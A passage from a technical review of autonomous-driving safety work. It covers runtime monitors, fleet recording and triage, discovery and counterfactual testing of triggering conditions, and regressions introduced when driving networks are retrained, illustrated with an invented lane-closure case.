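| **Time per answer** | 46.9 s (median) | 0.485 s |
| **Distance covered at 100 km/h** | 1.3 km | 13 m |

Adejumo and colleagues measured a delay of 47 seconds in a variant that used hand-marked decision times and was almost as accurate. An answer that late can help engineers sort recordings but cannot prevent a collision. The smaller model gives answers quickly enough to act on, but at its false alarm rate, it would raise about 840 false alarms an hour with a new window every two seconds.

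In the variant with marked decision times, the larger model detected 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to an unusual hazard, the kind of failure the invented car makes at the lane closure. The comparison also treated "continue" and "slow" as compatible, so the monitor would have raised no alarm if the VLM had answered that the car should slow down for the cones and the car had driven on at full speed. Performance on real roads may be even lower, because all the clips were artificial and the researchers chose the wording of one instruction by trying more than 30 versions on the same clips.

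Runwal and colleagues also found that compressing a model to save memory can make it miss most anomalies without lowering its overall accuracy. One 4-bit version performed about as well as an 8-bit version on still images, but on video it detected only 7 of the 66 anomalies. Its overall accuracy rose from 59.8% to 68.7% because it labelled most windows normal, which most of them were. A reviewer should therefore ask for the detection rate of the exact version that runs in the car. The researchers set targets of 80% precision (the share of alarms that are real) and 90% detection. No version reached the detection target, and precision on video was below 40%. They conclude that the monitor must not be the only safety layer.

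A language model can also judge whether a planned path matches the reason given for it. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 writes a short reason for each path, such as "nudge left" to pass a parked car. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) used language models to compare the paths with these reasons. They examined 100 plans with sound reasons, and nine of the plans were unsafe.

| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) |
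|---|---|---|
| Novelty score from image reconstruction, better version | 3 | 16 |
| Another road user within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 |
| Path against stated reason, most accurate judge | 7 | 18 |
| Path against stated reason, fastest judge | 7 | 38 |

The fastest judge needed about 0.1 s per plan and raised more false alarms than the slower ones, but it didn't miss any more detections in this small sample. The researchers had already removed 50 of 150 plans by hand because the stated reasons were unreliable, for example mentioning a vehicle that was not in the lane. A car on the road would have to do this screening itself. At the lane closure, a driving model that failed to detect the cones might output "keep lane because the road ahead is clear" and plan a matching path, which this monitor would accept.

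### From a claim to a measured threshold

An alarm concerns one car at one moment, but a developer also needs to know whether the safety case for releasing the cars still holds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety performance indicator tests one claim in that argument by comparing a measured quantity with a threshold. Koopman and Wagner take this kind of indicator from UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products. Indicators include lagging measures, such as crashes, and leading measures, which can show a problem before anyone is hurt.

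For the lane closure, the invented developer could build a leading indicator in four steps.

1. The safety case claims that the car detects cones early enough to stay out of a closed lane.
2. Engineers make the claim measurable: in at least 99% of drives past a closure, the detector reports the first cone with a confidence above 0.5 from at least 80 m away.
3. The cars collect the measurements without human labels. A cone that the detector misses at 80 m is usually easy to recognise at 15 m, so software can trace it back through the recording and find where confident detection began.
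4. Engineers set the alarm level. At a true rate of 1%, they would expect ten late detections in 1,000 drives. They investigate if there are 19 or more, which would happen by chance in fewer than one sample in 100.

Suppose the fleet records 25 late detections. Engineers watch the recordings and find that 18 show unlit roadworks with bright old paint, where the lane network also drew a lane through the cones. In all 18, the car happened to be in the open lane and passed safely. The developer has discovered the unknown hazardous scenario without a crash or a near miss.

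The indicator could also have missed the problem if only two of the 1,000 drives had involved old paint, because the total would have been nine and the average would have looked acceptable. Salvi and colleagues propose a separate limit for each group of driving conditions, but this would help only if somebody had already listed old paint as a condition.

Successful interventions should count too. If the cone rule stops the car in time, nobody is hurt, but the planner has still violated the claim that it avoids closed lanes. Koopman and Wagner argue that developers must respond to near misses as well as crashes. Near misses are usually much more common, so fixing their root causes can build confidence faster than waiting for losses.

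### What the car does after an alarm

The right response depends on how certain the alarm is, how far away the hazard is and what surrounds the car.

| Response | When it is suitable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and keep a longer distance | Uncertain alarm, or hazard still far away | Sudden slowing can surprise traffic behind |
| Hand over to a person in the car | Hazard many seconds away | A ten-second handover takes 278 m at 100 km/h |
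| Ask remote staff | Car already slow or stationary | Delay, or a lost connection |
| Switch to a backup planner | A safe path still exists | The backup may use the same faulty scene |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | The car cannot continue safely | The car may stop in a dangerous place |

When the cone rule raises its alarm 66 m before the closure, only the car can respond in time. It can change lanes if the neighbouring lane is free, or brake if a truck is alongside. Remote staff can help once the car has stopped. In the architecture of Aslam and colleagues, an operator can change the driving mode, steer the car remotely or send someone to the scene.

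Rejecting a bad plan may not restore safe progress if the planner keeps producing the same one, so *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a recovery planner for such cases. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. Its monitor predicts the movements of the car and other road users for three seconds and checks for collisions and ignored stop signals. If it finds a hazard in enough recent plans, a simpler rule-based planner takes over, and the original planner regains control only after an unbroken series of safe plans. In simulation, *ARGUS* prevented 64% of safety violations.

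ARGUS also treats stopping in the wrong place as a hazard. Suppose the example car stops in a live freeway lane, and a driver approaching at 100 km/h realises from 80 m away that it is stationary. A driver who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² still hits the car at about 64 km/h. Where possible, the car should therefore slow down early and continue to a shoulder or an exit. Stopping in the lane is justified when driving on would be worse, for example when the only way forward leads towards a road crew.

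Requiring an alarm to persist reduces both needless interventions and the number of real problems detected. When Yu and colleagues required two consecutive flags from one of their smaller judges, the share of flagged plans that really contradicted the stated reason rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of contradictions detected fell from 88% to 60%.

### What independence costs

Rule-based monitors use little processor time and memory. The one that Yang and Wang tested used under 1 MB of memory and less than 0.1% of the processor time used by the detector it monitored. A separate lidar path needs its own sensor, calibration and software, and the VLM that took 47 seconds ran on a data-centre processor. Each additional monitor also adds false alarms.

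A monitor that shares the planner's inputs can still help when the planner responds badly to a correctly detected scene. ARGUS builds its overhead view of the road from camera images, so it could catch a planner that ignores cones the camera network detected, but it would probably fail if the network missed them. Wang and colleagues tested ARGUS with both camera-derived scenes and perfect information from the simulator, so the overall figure of 64% does not isolate the effect of perception errors.

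Separate hardware does not guarantee that the monitor is independent of the planner, because the teams that build them can both assume that lane markings are valid. The useful measure is the monitor's detection rate for the planner's actual failures, which may be much lower than its rate for hazards in general. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous error at one in every 10,000 roadwork sites. If the monitor catches 90% of those errors, one site in 100,000 remains dangerous. If it catches only 40% of them, despite catching 90% of hazards in a general test, the remaining risk is six times as high. At a lane closure, a simple lidar rule that ignores paint may therefore add more safety than a second camera network with a better average score.

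## Finding and confirming new triggering conditions in fleet data

Suppose one of the invented developer's cars has driven into a closed lane at night without any monitor raising an alarm. Nobody was working there, and the car ran over a few cones and kept driving. The developer can still learn from the event if the car saved a recording and somebody recognises what it shows. Cars record and upload short clips, software groups and ranks them, and people review the most suspicious ones. Engineers then reproduce the behaviour, work out what triggered it and add the triggering condition to the scenario catalogue.

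### What makes a car save a recording

*Intelligent Anomaly Recording (IAR)*, a project at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany, is based on the premise that recording and evaluating all relevant data from a fleet is practically impossible. If 3,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and produce 100 megabytes of sensor data a second, together they generate about 11 petabytes a day. If each car saves only one 30-second clip an hour, the daily total falls to 90 terabytes, or 30 gigabytes per car. Each car would still need 80 minutes a day to upload its clips at 50 megabits a second.

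Recording triggers determine which 30 seconds of data a car keeps. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026) builds each trigger from yes-or-no conditions, such as "the detector reports more than five people". A language model translates an engineer's request into these conditions, and the car checks them as new data arrive. The car keeps its most recent data in a cache and stores the cache when any trigger is true. The cache has to go back far enough to include the cause of the event. For example, a car that brakes hard at a row of cones made its mistake several seconds earlier.

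| Recording trigger | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Late reactions and needless stops | Hazards that the car never reacts to |
| Takeover by a person | Behaviour that worries the driver | Hazards that the driver overlooks, and all events in a car without a driver |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | Situations that the car recognises it cannot handle | Confident mistakes |
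| Sensor discrepancy | Objects that one sensor misses or misplaces | Errors that the sensors share, and bad plans based on a correct scene |
| Novelty score | Unfamiliar objects and conditions | Familiar objects in a dangerous arrangement |
| Shadow-mode disagreement | Situations in which two drivers or software versions choose differently | Mistakes that both make |
| Outside complaint | Dangerous behaviour that the car judged normal | Events that nobody sees or reports |

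According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, ISO 21448 suggests capturing emergency reactions, unexpected takeovers and events that end in a minimal risk condition. The car in the closed lane produces none of these, because its software detects no problem and nobody inside notices one. Adejumo and colleagues based some of their test cases on real incidents in which automated vehicles interfered with firefighting, failed on a flooded road or passed a school bus showing its stop signal. A car that misclassifies a flooded road as an ordinary one would not brake, stop or save a clip because of the water.

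Comparing sensors could catch the lane closure if the lidar detects the cones better than the camera does. *Intelligent Anomaly Recording* (Fertig and Botsch) proposes learning patterns of disagreement between the object lists from camera, lidar and radar, and using them to trigger recordings. A later monitor, described in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026), needs only one object list. The researchers knew of no public dataset with labelled anomalies of this kind, so they tested the monitor by adding speed errors of about 5 m/s to objects tracked in real traffic. It found 23.4% of the altered objects when it wrongly flagged 1% of the normal ones, and 52.9% when it wrongly flagged 5%. In a car that tracks 1,000 objects an hour, even wrongly flagging 1% would cause about ten false recordings an hour.

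Novelty triggers depend on what the software treats as normal. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition of normal usually stays fixed until the developer retrains the detector. Cars can therefore keep recording a new type of scooter long after the developer has enough examples. The paper proposes valuing each new clip by how much it would improve the existing dataset. This saves storage but distorts counts, because cars would stop saving roadworks once the dataset had enough of them. A small random sample, recorded regardless of the triggers, would preserve the true proportions.

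Shadow mode can detect the lane closure while a person is driving. The software plans a path through the cones, the driver changes lanes, and the car saves a clip because the two differ. *A machine learning environment for evaluating autonomous driving software* (2020) applied the same principle in simulation, saving both histories when the driving software's picture of the scene differed too much from the simulator's. When the car drives itself, it compares two versions of the software instead. If the developer trained both versions on the same recordings, both may plan a path through the closed lane. Many disagreements are harmless, for example when one version changes lanes slightly earlier. Because the version in shadow mode never controls the car, a disagreement does not show what would have happened if the car had followed that version's plan.

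Complaints from passengers, other drivers or road crews do not depend on the car's own judgement. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists feedback from riders and communities as a source, alongside an AI "Critic" that examines the millions of miles its robotaxis drive each week. The company warns that without a robust Critic, its driving software risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the driving software, simulator and Critic all build on the same foundation model. The Critic analyses logs after the drive, so it can in principle use what happened later, but a blind spot in the shared model could still affect all three.

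### What the car can upload

Cars can save bandwidth by sending a description of a drive instead of the sensor data. Reichenbächer and colleagues, who work with data from Mercedes-Benz production cars, divide each vehicle's motion into actions such as following or changing lanes. They fit a polynomial with six coefficients to most actions. For a ten-second action sampled ten times a second, this replaces 100 values of a coordinate with six. Engineers can convert the result into a simulation, but it contains only the vehicles' movements. For the lane closure, it would show the car driving straight on but not the bright paint that misled it.

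A car can also adjust how much it sends. In *Agentic Reasoning over Grounded, Unified Semantics for Autonomous Vehicle Networks* (2026), each vehicle sets its transmission rate from a novelty score and the quality of its connection. The score compares the current scene with a running average of what that vehicle has recently seen. An observation's weight in the average halves after about 14 updates, so a car that drives through long roadworks would soon treat them as normal. A rare event in an area with poor reception might also reach the developer late or in less detail.

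Privacy also limits what can be collected, because video can show faces, number plates and the places people visit. Reichenbächer and colleagues list personal data protection, storage and bandwidth among the constraints on collection. Some protective measures remove evidence. Deleting locations prevents engineers from noticing that ten events happened on the same stretch of road, and blurring faces may hide where a pedestrian was looking. One compromise is to upload descriptions of all events and request video only for the few that engineers need to examine.

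### From 30,000 clips to 30

At one recording an hour, the 3,000 cars produce 30,000 clips a day. If they average 60 km/h, they cover 1.8 million km in that time. At the rate assumed earlier, one per million kilometres, they encounter about two closures with misleading old paint. Suppose the car at one closure is already in the open lane, while the car at the other drives through the cones and saves a clip because its camera and lidar disagree. The table shows what happens to that clip in a day's triage, using invented rates.

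| Step | Assumed rate | Clips left | Chance of keeping the lane-closure clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 40% removed | 18,000 | 95% |
| Group similar clips | 2,000 groups, three random clips kept from each | 6,000 | 1.5% |
| Screen automatically | 5% passed on | 300 | 50% |
| Review by people | 10% passed on | 30 | 80% |

The clip has about a 0.6% chance of passing all four steps, so the developer would need about 175 days on average to find the problem, even though one of its cars enters a closed lane every day.

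Most of the loss happens during grouping. The software puts the clip in a group of 200 night-time drives past roadworks, nearly all of them uneventful, and keeps three at random. Screening all 18,000 clips first would be better. The screening would have to be stricter to pass on the same 300 clips, and might keep the lane-closure clip only 35% of the time. The overall chance would still rise to about 27%, and the average wait would fall to about four days. Reviewers could then use the groups to work through similar clips together. At five minutes per clip, 300 clips take 25 hours, or about a working day for three people.

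Removing duplicate clips can also discard evidence. *Dynasto* identifies near-identical failures in simulation by comparing the relative positions and speeds of two vehicles just before they collide. A similar comparison of fleet clips could merge a clip of a car driving over misleading paint with a clip of a car driving over fresh markings, because the vehicles moved the same way. The software should at least count the clips it merges, since a mistake made by ten cars at one site matters more than a mistake made by one car.

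Labels for the type of driving could make the groups more informative. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) suggests, as future work, labelling each stretch of a fleet log with one of 21 driving behaviours and the conditions at the time. This would show which combinations the fleet has rarely recorded, such as changing lanes for roadworks at night.

Tests may greatly overstate how well automatic screening works. In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) ranked clips by how poorly a model predicted hidden parts of the video. When most of the clips worth reviewing came from different datasets than the routine clips, the average precision was 0.89, against 0.50 for a random ranking. When both kinds came from the same dataset, it fell to 0.29, against 0.24 for a random ranking. The score mostly reflected which dataset a clip came from. A developer could get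 a similarly inflated result by testing a screening tool on a mix of its own routine drives and dramatic clips from elsewhere.

Pavuluri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled examples, and it reached 0.50 on the fairer test. But people have to supply the labels, and they may never have marked anything like the lane closure as important. Developers can check for such gaps by having reviewers watch a random sample of rejected clips, though this gives only weak assurance. If reviewers watch 30 rejected clips a day for 100 days and find no hazard, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one hazard per 1,000 rejected clips. With nearly 18,000 rejections a day, the system could still be discarding up to about 18 hazardous clips daily.

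According to Werling and colleagues, a dedicated BMW team analyses every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock. If incidents cluster unexpectedly in a region or on a stretch of road, fixed criteria require BMW to shut down the function there immediately. The shutdown protects people before engineers know the cause. This monitoring works best when the triggering condition stays in one place, such as a tunnel entrance where the light changes suddenly. It would not find lane closures, because they move from night to night and the invented car performs no minimal risk manoeuvre at them.

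Clusters can also arise by chance. Suppose a developer monitors 1,000 stretches of road, each with an average of one such manoeuvre every two weeks. In a typical week, one or two stretches will have four or more without a special cause. Closing them for a few days does little harm compared with ignoring a real danger, so a low threshold is reasonable here.

### Finding scenes that known conditions do not explain

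A suspicious clip may have a known cause, such as a parked van that hid a pedestrian. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for finding scenes that the known triggering conditions do not explain. The paper tests it on a neural network that detects objects in data from four roof-mounted lidars, using recordings made mostly on European highways.

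1. Two experts drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions affect which others and how strongly. In their diagram, the chance that the detector misses an object depends on occlusion (something hides the object), truncation (part of it is out of view) and reflection. Weather affects reflection through the road surface and the lighting.
2. The researchers estimated the probabilities from a random 80% of the data. For example, if the detector missed 20 of 1,000 objects under one combination of conditions, the probability of a miss under that combination is 2%.
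3. For each object in the other 20%, they looked up the probability of what had actually happened. They then calculated a p-value, the share of training objects with an equally or less probable outcome. A missed object that was fully visible gets a low p-value, because no known condition explains the miss.
4. They flagged a scene if more than 5% of its objects had p-values below 5%. Because many objects have the same probability, each p-value is a range, and an object whose range includes 5% counts only in part. A range from 4.5% to 5.5% counts as half an object.
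5. Experts examined the flagged scenes and suggested new conditions. The researchers added a suggested condition to the network, estimated the probabilities again and checked whether the number of flagged scenes fell.

On average, the method flagged about 3.7% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to examine. In the test for missed objects, the experts found a possible new condition in 33 of 62 flagged scenes. Dense traffic and vehicle dimensions came up most often, 20 times each. In eight cases, the experts suspected an error in the reference labels. The researchers then tested several changes to the network.

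| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed objects | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) affects missed objects | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Highway or urban setting affects missed objects | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
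| Truncation removed | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The result for the urban setting was inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,500 data points came from urban roads. Construction, the suggestion closest to the invented lane closure, came up twice, but the researchers could not test it because their data had no labels for it. The method therefore finds candidates more easily than it confirms them, and most fleet clips arrive without labels.

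It also has a multiple-testing problem. If each scene had a 5% chance of being flagged at random, the 18,000 clips in the triage example would produce about 900 flagged clips a day, even if the network already included every relevant condition. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a scene may be flagged by chance, and let the experts classify it as a random occurrence. The experts did so for 29 of the 62 scenes. But people who look for something unusual in a traffic scene will often find it, so the experts' explanations for other scenes can be coincidences too.

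A stricter threshold reduces false findings. At a false-alarm rate of one in 18,000, chance would produce only about one flagged clip a day, but the method would miss conditions with weak effects. Engineers can also test each suggested condition once on new drives that were not used to suggest it. Adee and colleagues repeated their analysis with different random splits of the same data. This shows whether a result depends on one split, but it does not replace testing on new drives.

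Even an accepted condition may not be the cause. Adee and colleagues note that a third factor they did not include could explain the apparent effect of traffic density. Their study also measured missed objects rather than vehicle behaviour, so it does not show that dense traffic triggers a hazard.

### Changing one thing at a time

To establish a cause, engineers have to change the suspected condition and see whether the behaviour changes. They first replay the recorded sensor data through the same software version that drove the car. If the wrong lane estimate does not reappear, the cause may be a hardware fault or a timing problem instead of a functional insufficiency.

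To test a different reaction, engineers need a closed-loop simulation, in which other road users respond to the car. Waymo points out that the other traffic in a replayed recording does not respond. If the car changes lanes, a recorded truck may drive straight through it. For the lane closure, the simulation must also include the camera images, because the failure begins with the camera network's perception of the scene.

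Engineers then rerun the event with only one factor changed, a method called counterfactual replay. In the invented case, the car was in the right-hand lane on a dark night, with bright old paint on the road and a truck alongside. Engineers run each version 100 times with small variations in speed and position.

| Version | Runs in which the car enters the closed lane |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 92 |
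| In daylight | 6 |
| Without the old paint | 2 |
| Without the truck | 91 |

Darkness and old paint both contribute to the failure, but the truck makes no difference. Engineers can check whether the two factors are sufficient by adding them to a lane closure that the car handled well. If the car then enters the closed lane, they have stronger evidence that the explanation also applies to other sites.

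Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause when there are two. If a line of fresh tar runs beside the old paint and each could mislead the car on its own, removing just one changes nothing, and engineers might wrongly rule out both. Engineers also need to test with both removed. Editing an image can also affect the network's output by leaving unnatural textures. As a control, engineers can erase the paint and then redraw it in the same place. If the car now avoids the closed lane, the editing itself has influenced the result.

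A planner can change its path in response to a hazard and still drive unsafely. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) tested seven planners on pairs of original and edited scenes with the same navigation command and vehicle history. The planner whose path changed most was not the safest, and even the best planner responded to the added hazard as required in only 21% of cases. Engineers should therefore record both how far the car's path moved and whether the car stayed out of the closed lane.

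When many factors could matter, engineers can vary them all at random and calculate how much each contributes to the risk. BMW used this method, called sensitivity analysis, to develop a speed cap that addresses the risk from vehicles stopped between two lanes. Fleet data showed that these vehicles stopped there because the neighbouring lane was congested, so the engineers could limit the car's speed relative to that lane instead of slowing it down everywhere.

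### How often the condition occurs

The number of saved clips does not show how common a triggering condition is, because it also depends on which recording triggers fired. Once engineers identify the condition, they can send the cars a new trigger that counts occurrences without uploading video. In 30 days, the 3,000 cars drive 54 million km. If they count 54 dark closures with bright old paint, the estimated rate is 1 per million km, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.75 to 1.3 per million km. If the cars are in the closed lane at half of these closures and nearly always fail to leave it, the hazardous behaviour occurs about once every 2 million km.

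The accuracy of the count depends on how well the cars recognise the condition. A counter that relies on confident cone detections at long range would miss the closures that cause the failure. The cars can instead count cones once they are close enough to recognise them, and engineers can compare the result with road authorities' records of lane closures. If the cars counted only half of the recorded closures, the true rate would be about twice the estimate. Engineers also need to know how often people are working beyond the cones.

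The catalogue entry should describe the triggering condition (bright old paint leading into cones in the dark) as well as the event. It should also include links to the original clip and the simulation file, the results of the counterfactual replays, and the estimated frequency with its uncertainty. Clips that engineers cannot explain should stay on file, because engineers may see what they have in common when a second example appears.

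Waymo's published account of its learning loop does not mention this step. The Critic flags poor driving, and the company generates better behaviour as training data and tests the result in simulation before release. This can correct a mistake without anyone identifying its cause. But if the invented developer knows the old paint was responsible, it can test the next version with other cone layouts, at other brightness levels and on wet roads, instead of checking only that the car now handles the site in the clip.

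## How retraining creates new failures and makes monitors stale

Once the hypothetical developer knows that bright old paint leads its car into closed lanes at night, it can retrain the car's networks on recordings of such closures. The updated car may then avoid the closed lane but fail in scenarios that the deployed checkpoint handled safely. The scenario catalogue still lists those scenarios as known and not hazardous, and nobody will notice the change unless someone retests them. Retraining can also weaken the monitors that might have raised an alarm.

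### Three ways an update can break something that worked

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. Forgetting happens because the same weights also support older abilities. If the examples don't exercise those abilities, training can damage them without increasing the training error. For example, if the developer fine-tuned the lane network only on closures at night, the network might become worse at finding the lane on a wet morning.

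Retraining on the old and new recordings together reduces forgetting but changes the mix of data. Suppose the original training set had 10,000 clips with cones, and the car had to leave its lane in 100 of them. If the developer adds 5,000 clips of lane closures, the share of cone clips in which the car must leave its lane rises from 1% to 34%. The new network may then change lanes for cones that a road crew has stacked on the shoulder. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes the same problem in classifiers. Training on the combined data gives a better model overall, but the new model gets many cases wrong that the old one got right.

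An update to one module can also make another module worse. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system that estimates depth from two cameras and uses the result to detect cars and pedestrians. They replaced the depth network with a more accurate one (average error 1.21, down from 1.28) and retrained the detectors to match. Average precision still fell from 39.9% to 38.8% for one car detector and from 34.4% to 27.6% for one pedestrian detector.

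The two detectors got worse for different reasons. The new depth network was more accurate nearby but less accurate far away, and most of the cars were far away, so the car detector got worse. The pedestrian detector was tested only on people within 20 m, where the depth estimates had improved, but it had also learned from distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth network helped, and precision rose from 30.5% to 34.2%.

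A module can also fail because nobody adjusted it to the update. Suppose the planner ignores objects with a confidence below 0.7. The old detector gave daytime cones a confidence of 0.9, although only 65% of such detections were correct. The retrained detector gives them 0.65, which is more accurate, so the planner now ignores cones it used to avoid. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) studies how to restore compatibility after a perception update, using driving performance in the CARLA simulator as its main measure. The most thorough method in the paper retrains everything downstream from scratch, and one that needs less computation starts retraining from the earlier weights.

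### Negative flips and the averages that hide them

A negative flip is a case that the deployed checkpoint handled correctly and the update gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of such cases among all *N* test cases:

NFR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[ old(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ and new(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *y*ᵢ ],

where *y*ᵢ is the correct answer for case *x*ᵢ, and **1** equals one if the condition in brackets is true and zero otherwise. For a driving scenario, "correct" can mean that the car passed a safety test.

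Suppose the invented developer runs both versions through 10,000 scenarios.

| | Update passes | Update fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployed checkpoint passes** | 9,200 | 300 negative flips |
| **Deployed checkpoint fails** | 400 positive flips | 100 |

The pass rate rises from 95% to 96%, as it would if the update had fixed 100 scenarios and broken none. The negative flip rate is 3% here but would be 0% in that case. Engineers still have to look at the 300 newly failing scenarios individually, because one in which the car drives towards a road crew matters more than dozens in which it stops too far from a kerb.

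Testing only borderline cases would miss some flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that flips can affect cases where the old model was highly confident, for example because of a misleading correlation in the data. It also reports that flips are most likely when an update adds new classes.

### Two planners and seven rounds of retraining

In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in two neural networks that plan a car's path, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. They trained PlanTF's deployed checkpoint on 300,000 samples and used Diffusion Planner's published weights. Both planners take a list of road users and a map as input, so the study does not cover perception.

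The researchers divided real driving logs from the nuPlan dataset into seven groups, such as following a vehicle, waiting for a pedestrian and standing in traffic. They trained each planner on one group after another, which produced seven successive versions. An eighth group, high-speed driving, appeared only in the tests. They compared four update methods for each planner, running each method twice in one order with different random seeds and once in reverse order, for a total of 24 core runs.

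Full fine-tuning changes every weight. The other three methods freeze the deployed planner and train adapters, which are small networks added between its layers. Each adapter compresses its input to 16 numbers, expands them and adds the result to the original signal. The expansion weights start at zero, so the planner initially drives exactly as before. Adapters increase PlanTF's size by up to 1.6% and Diffusion Planner's by up to 0.6%.

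Replay adds a small memory to the adapters. After training on a group, it stores 512 random samples and includes them in later rounds at a quarter of the new data's weight.

Gradient projection stores directions instead of samples. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, a change Δ*W* alters the output by Δ*W* *x*. The method finds the main directions of the inputs from earlier groups, collects them as perpendicular unit vectors in a matrix *B*, and replaces each gradient *G* with *G*(*I* − *BB*ᵀ). The remaining change doesn't alter the layer's output for inputs along those directions. For example, if all earlier inputs lay along the first of two axes, a gradient of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). In practice the protection was incomplete, because the optimiser modifies the gradient after the projection. In one traced run, about 10% of the update to the compressing layers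 fell in the protected directions.

### Better paths on paper, worse driving in simulation

The versions went through two tests. The open-loop test compares a planned path with the path that the human driver took, without letting the planner drive. The closed-loop test lets the planner drive for 20 seconds in a simulation where its actions affect what happens next. To pass, the car must avoid collisions that are its fault, stay on the drivable area, drive in the correct direction and make some progress. A car that barely moves also fails, so a failure is not always dangerous.

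The updated PlanTF beat the deployed one in the open-loop test in 6 of 12 runs, but scored lower in the closed-loop test in all 12. A developer who approved any update with a smaller open-loop error would have released six planners that drove worse in simulation. Four of the six came from the reverse-order runs, which ended with traffic-light intersections, a group PlanTF had already seen in its original training.

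The next table shows closed-loop results for the final versions in the main run, with other road users following their recorded paths. It covers 56 scenarios, eight from each trained group.

| Version | PlanTF score | Passes lost / gained | Diffusion Planner score | Passes lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed checkpoint | 0.528 | 32 passed | 0.823 | 48 passed |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
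| Adapters only | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

No update measurably improved closed-loop driving. Diffusion Planner's two small gains were well within the test's uncertainty, and none of the 96 confidence intervals for the final versions of the core runs lay entirely above zero.

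Retraining PlanTF with replay reduced its open-loop error from 3.56 m to 3.03 m. Its average closed-loop score fell by 0.074, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.182 to a gain of 0.036, so there is no clear change. The updated model failed 9 of the 32 scenarios that the deployed checkpoint had passed, and passed 5 that the deployed checkpoint had failed. Repeated runs in the simulator give the same result, so the nine new failures are not due to random variation between runs.

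The results do not show that replay or the new data caused all nine failures. When Li and colleagues trained the same method twice with different random seeds, the two final versions differed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. Another training run might therefore have caused failures in a different set of nine scenarios. But if this version were released, the cars would still have these nine failures.

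The versions between the first and last updates add more failures. If a developer had released all seven replay versions of PlanTF in turn, 23 of the 32 scenarios would have failed in at least one of them. Across the four methods, a typical PlanTF update changed the result of 26% to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it was training on. The net change in the pass rate was only 0.6 to 6 percentage points, because most losses and gains cancelled out.

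### What the protective methods did and did not protect

Adapters change few weights, but every input passes through them, so they can still change the planner's behaviour everywhere. For Diffusion Planner, adapters alone did more damage than full fine-tuning. Almost all of the damage came from training on one group, standing in traffic, which increased the average open-loop error on the other six groups by 8.2 m. Replay and gradient projection removed nearly all of this damage.

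The apparent benefit of replay depended on when the harmful group arrived. When it came last, Diffusion Planner with replay finished 0.51 points ahead of adapters alone. When it came fourth, the next update repaired most of the damage, and replay finished only 0.05 ahead. A developer testing only the final version would have concluded that replay hardly mattered, although an earlier version without it was far worse. When the group came first, replay did not help, because it had no stored samples yet.

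None of the methods stored data from the planners' original training, so they could not directly protect what the deployed checkpoints had learned before the first update. In PlanTF's main run, the first update accounted for 44% to 93% of the loss in closed-loop performance measured just after each group was learned. Backward transfer, a common measure of forgetting, cannot detect this loss because it compares the final model with the model just after it learned each group. Averaged over the 12 PlanTF runs, backward transfer was −0.007, which suggests almost no forgetting, but the final models scored 0.135 lower than the deployed checkpoint.

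Training on all seven groups at once avoided much of the damage. PlanTF with full fine-tuning scored 0.480, compared with 0.258 after sequential updates, and Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822, compared with 0.318. Neither model beat its deployed checkpoint. Updating in sequence therefore explains much of the loss, but not why more data failed to help.

### Seven reporting rules and the limits of the study

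Li and colleagues turned their findings into rules for reporting an update:

1. Let closed-loop tests decide, and use open-loop tests to detect a collapse.
2. Compare every update with the deployed checkpoint. Count the scenarios it newly fails, and compare that number with the difference between two random seeds.
3. Report the final, average and worst results over the series of updates.
4. Repeat the series with several seeds and several orders, including one that is not simply the reverse of another.
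5. Keep one group of scenarios for testing only. For Diffusion Planner with replay, the open-loop error on high-speed driving rose from 4.7 m to 7.9 m, although part of this may come from a change in how the researchers handled the weights.
6. State the cost of each method, including its memory and extra training, and whether projection acts on the gradients or on the final weight changes.
7. Disclose what each group contains, what the deployed checkpoint had already seen, and the technical settings.

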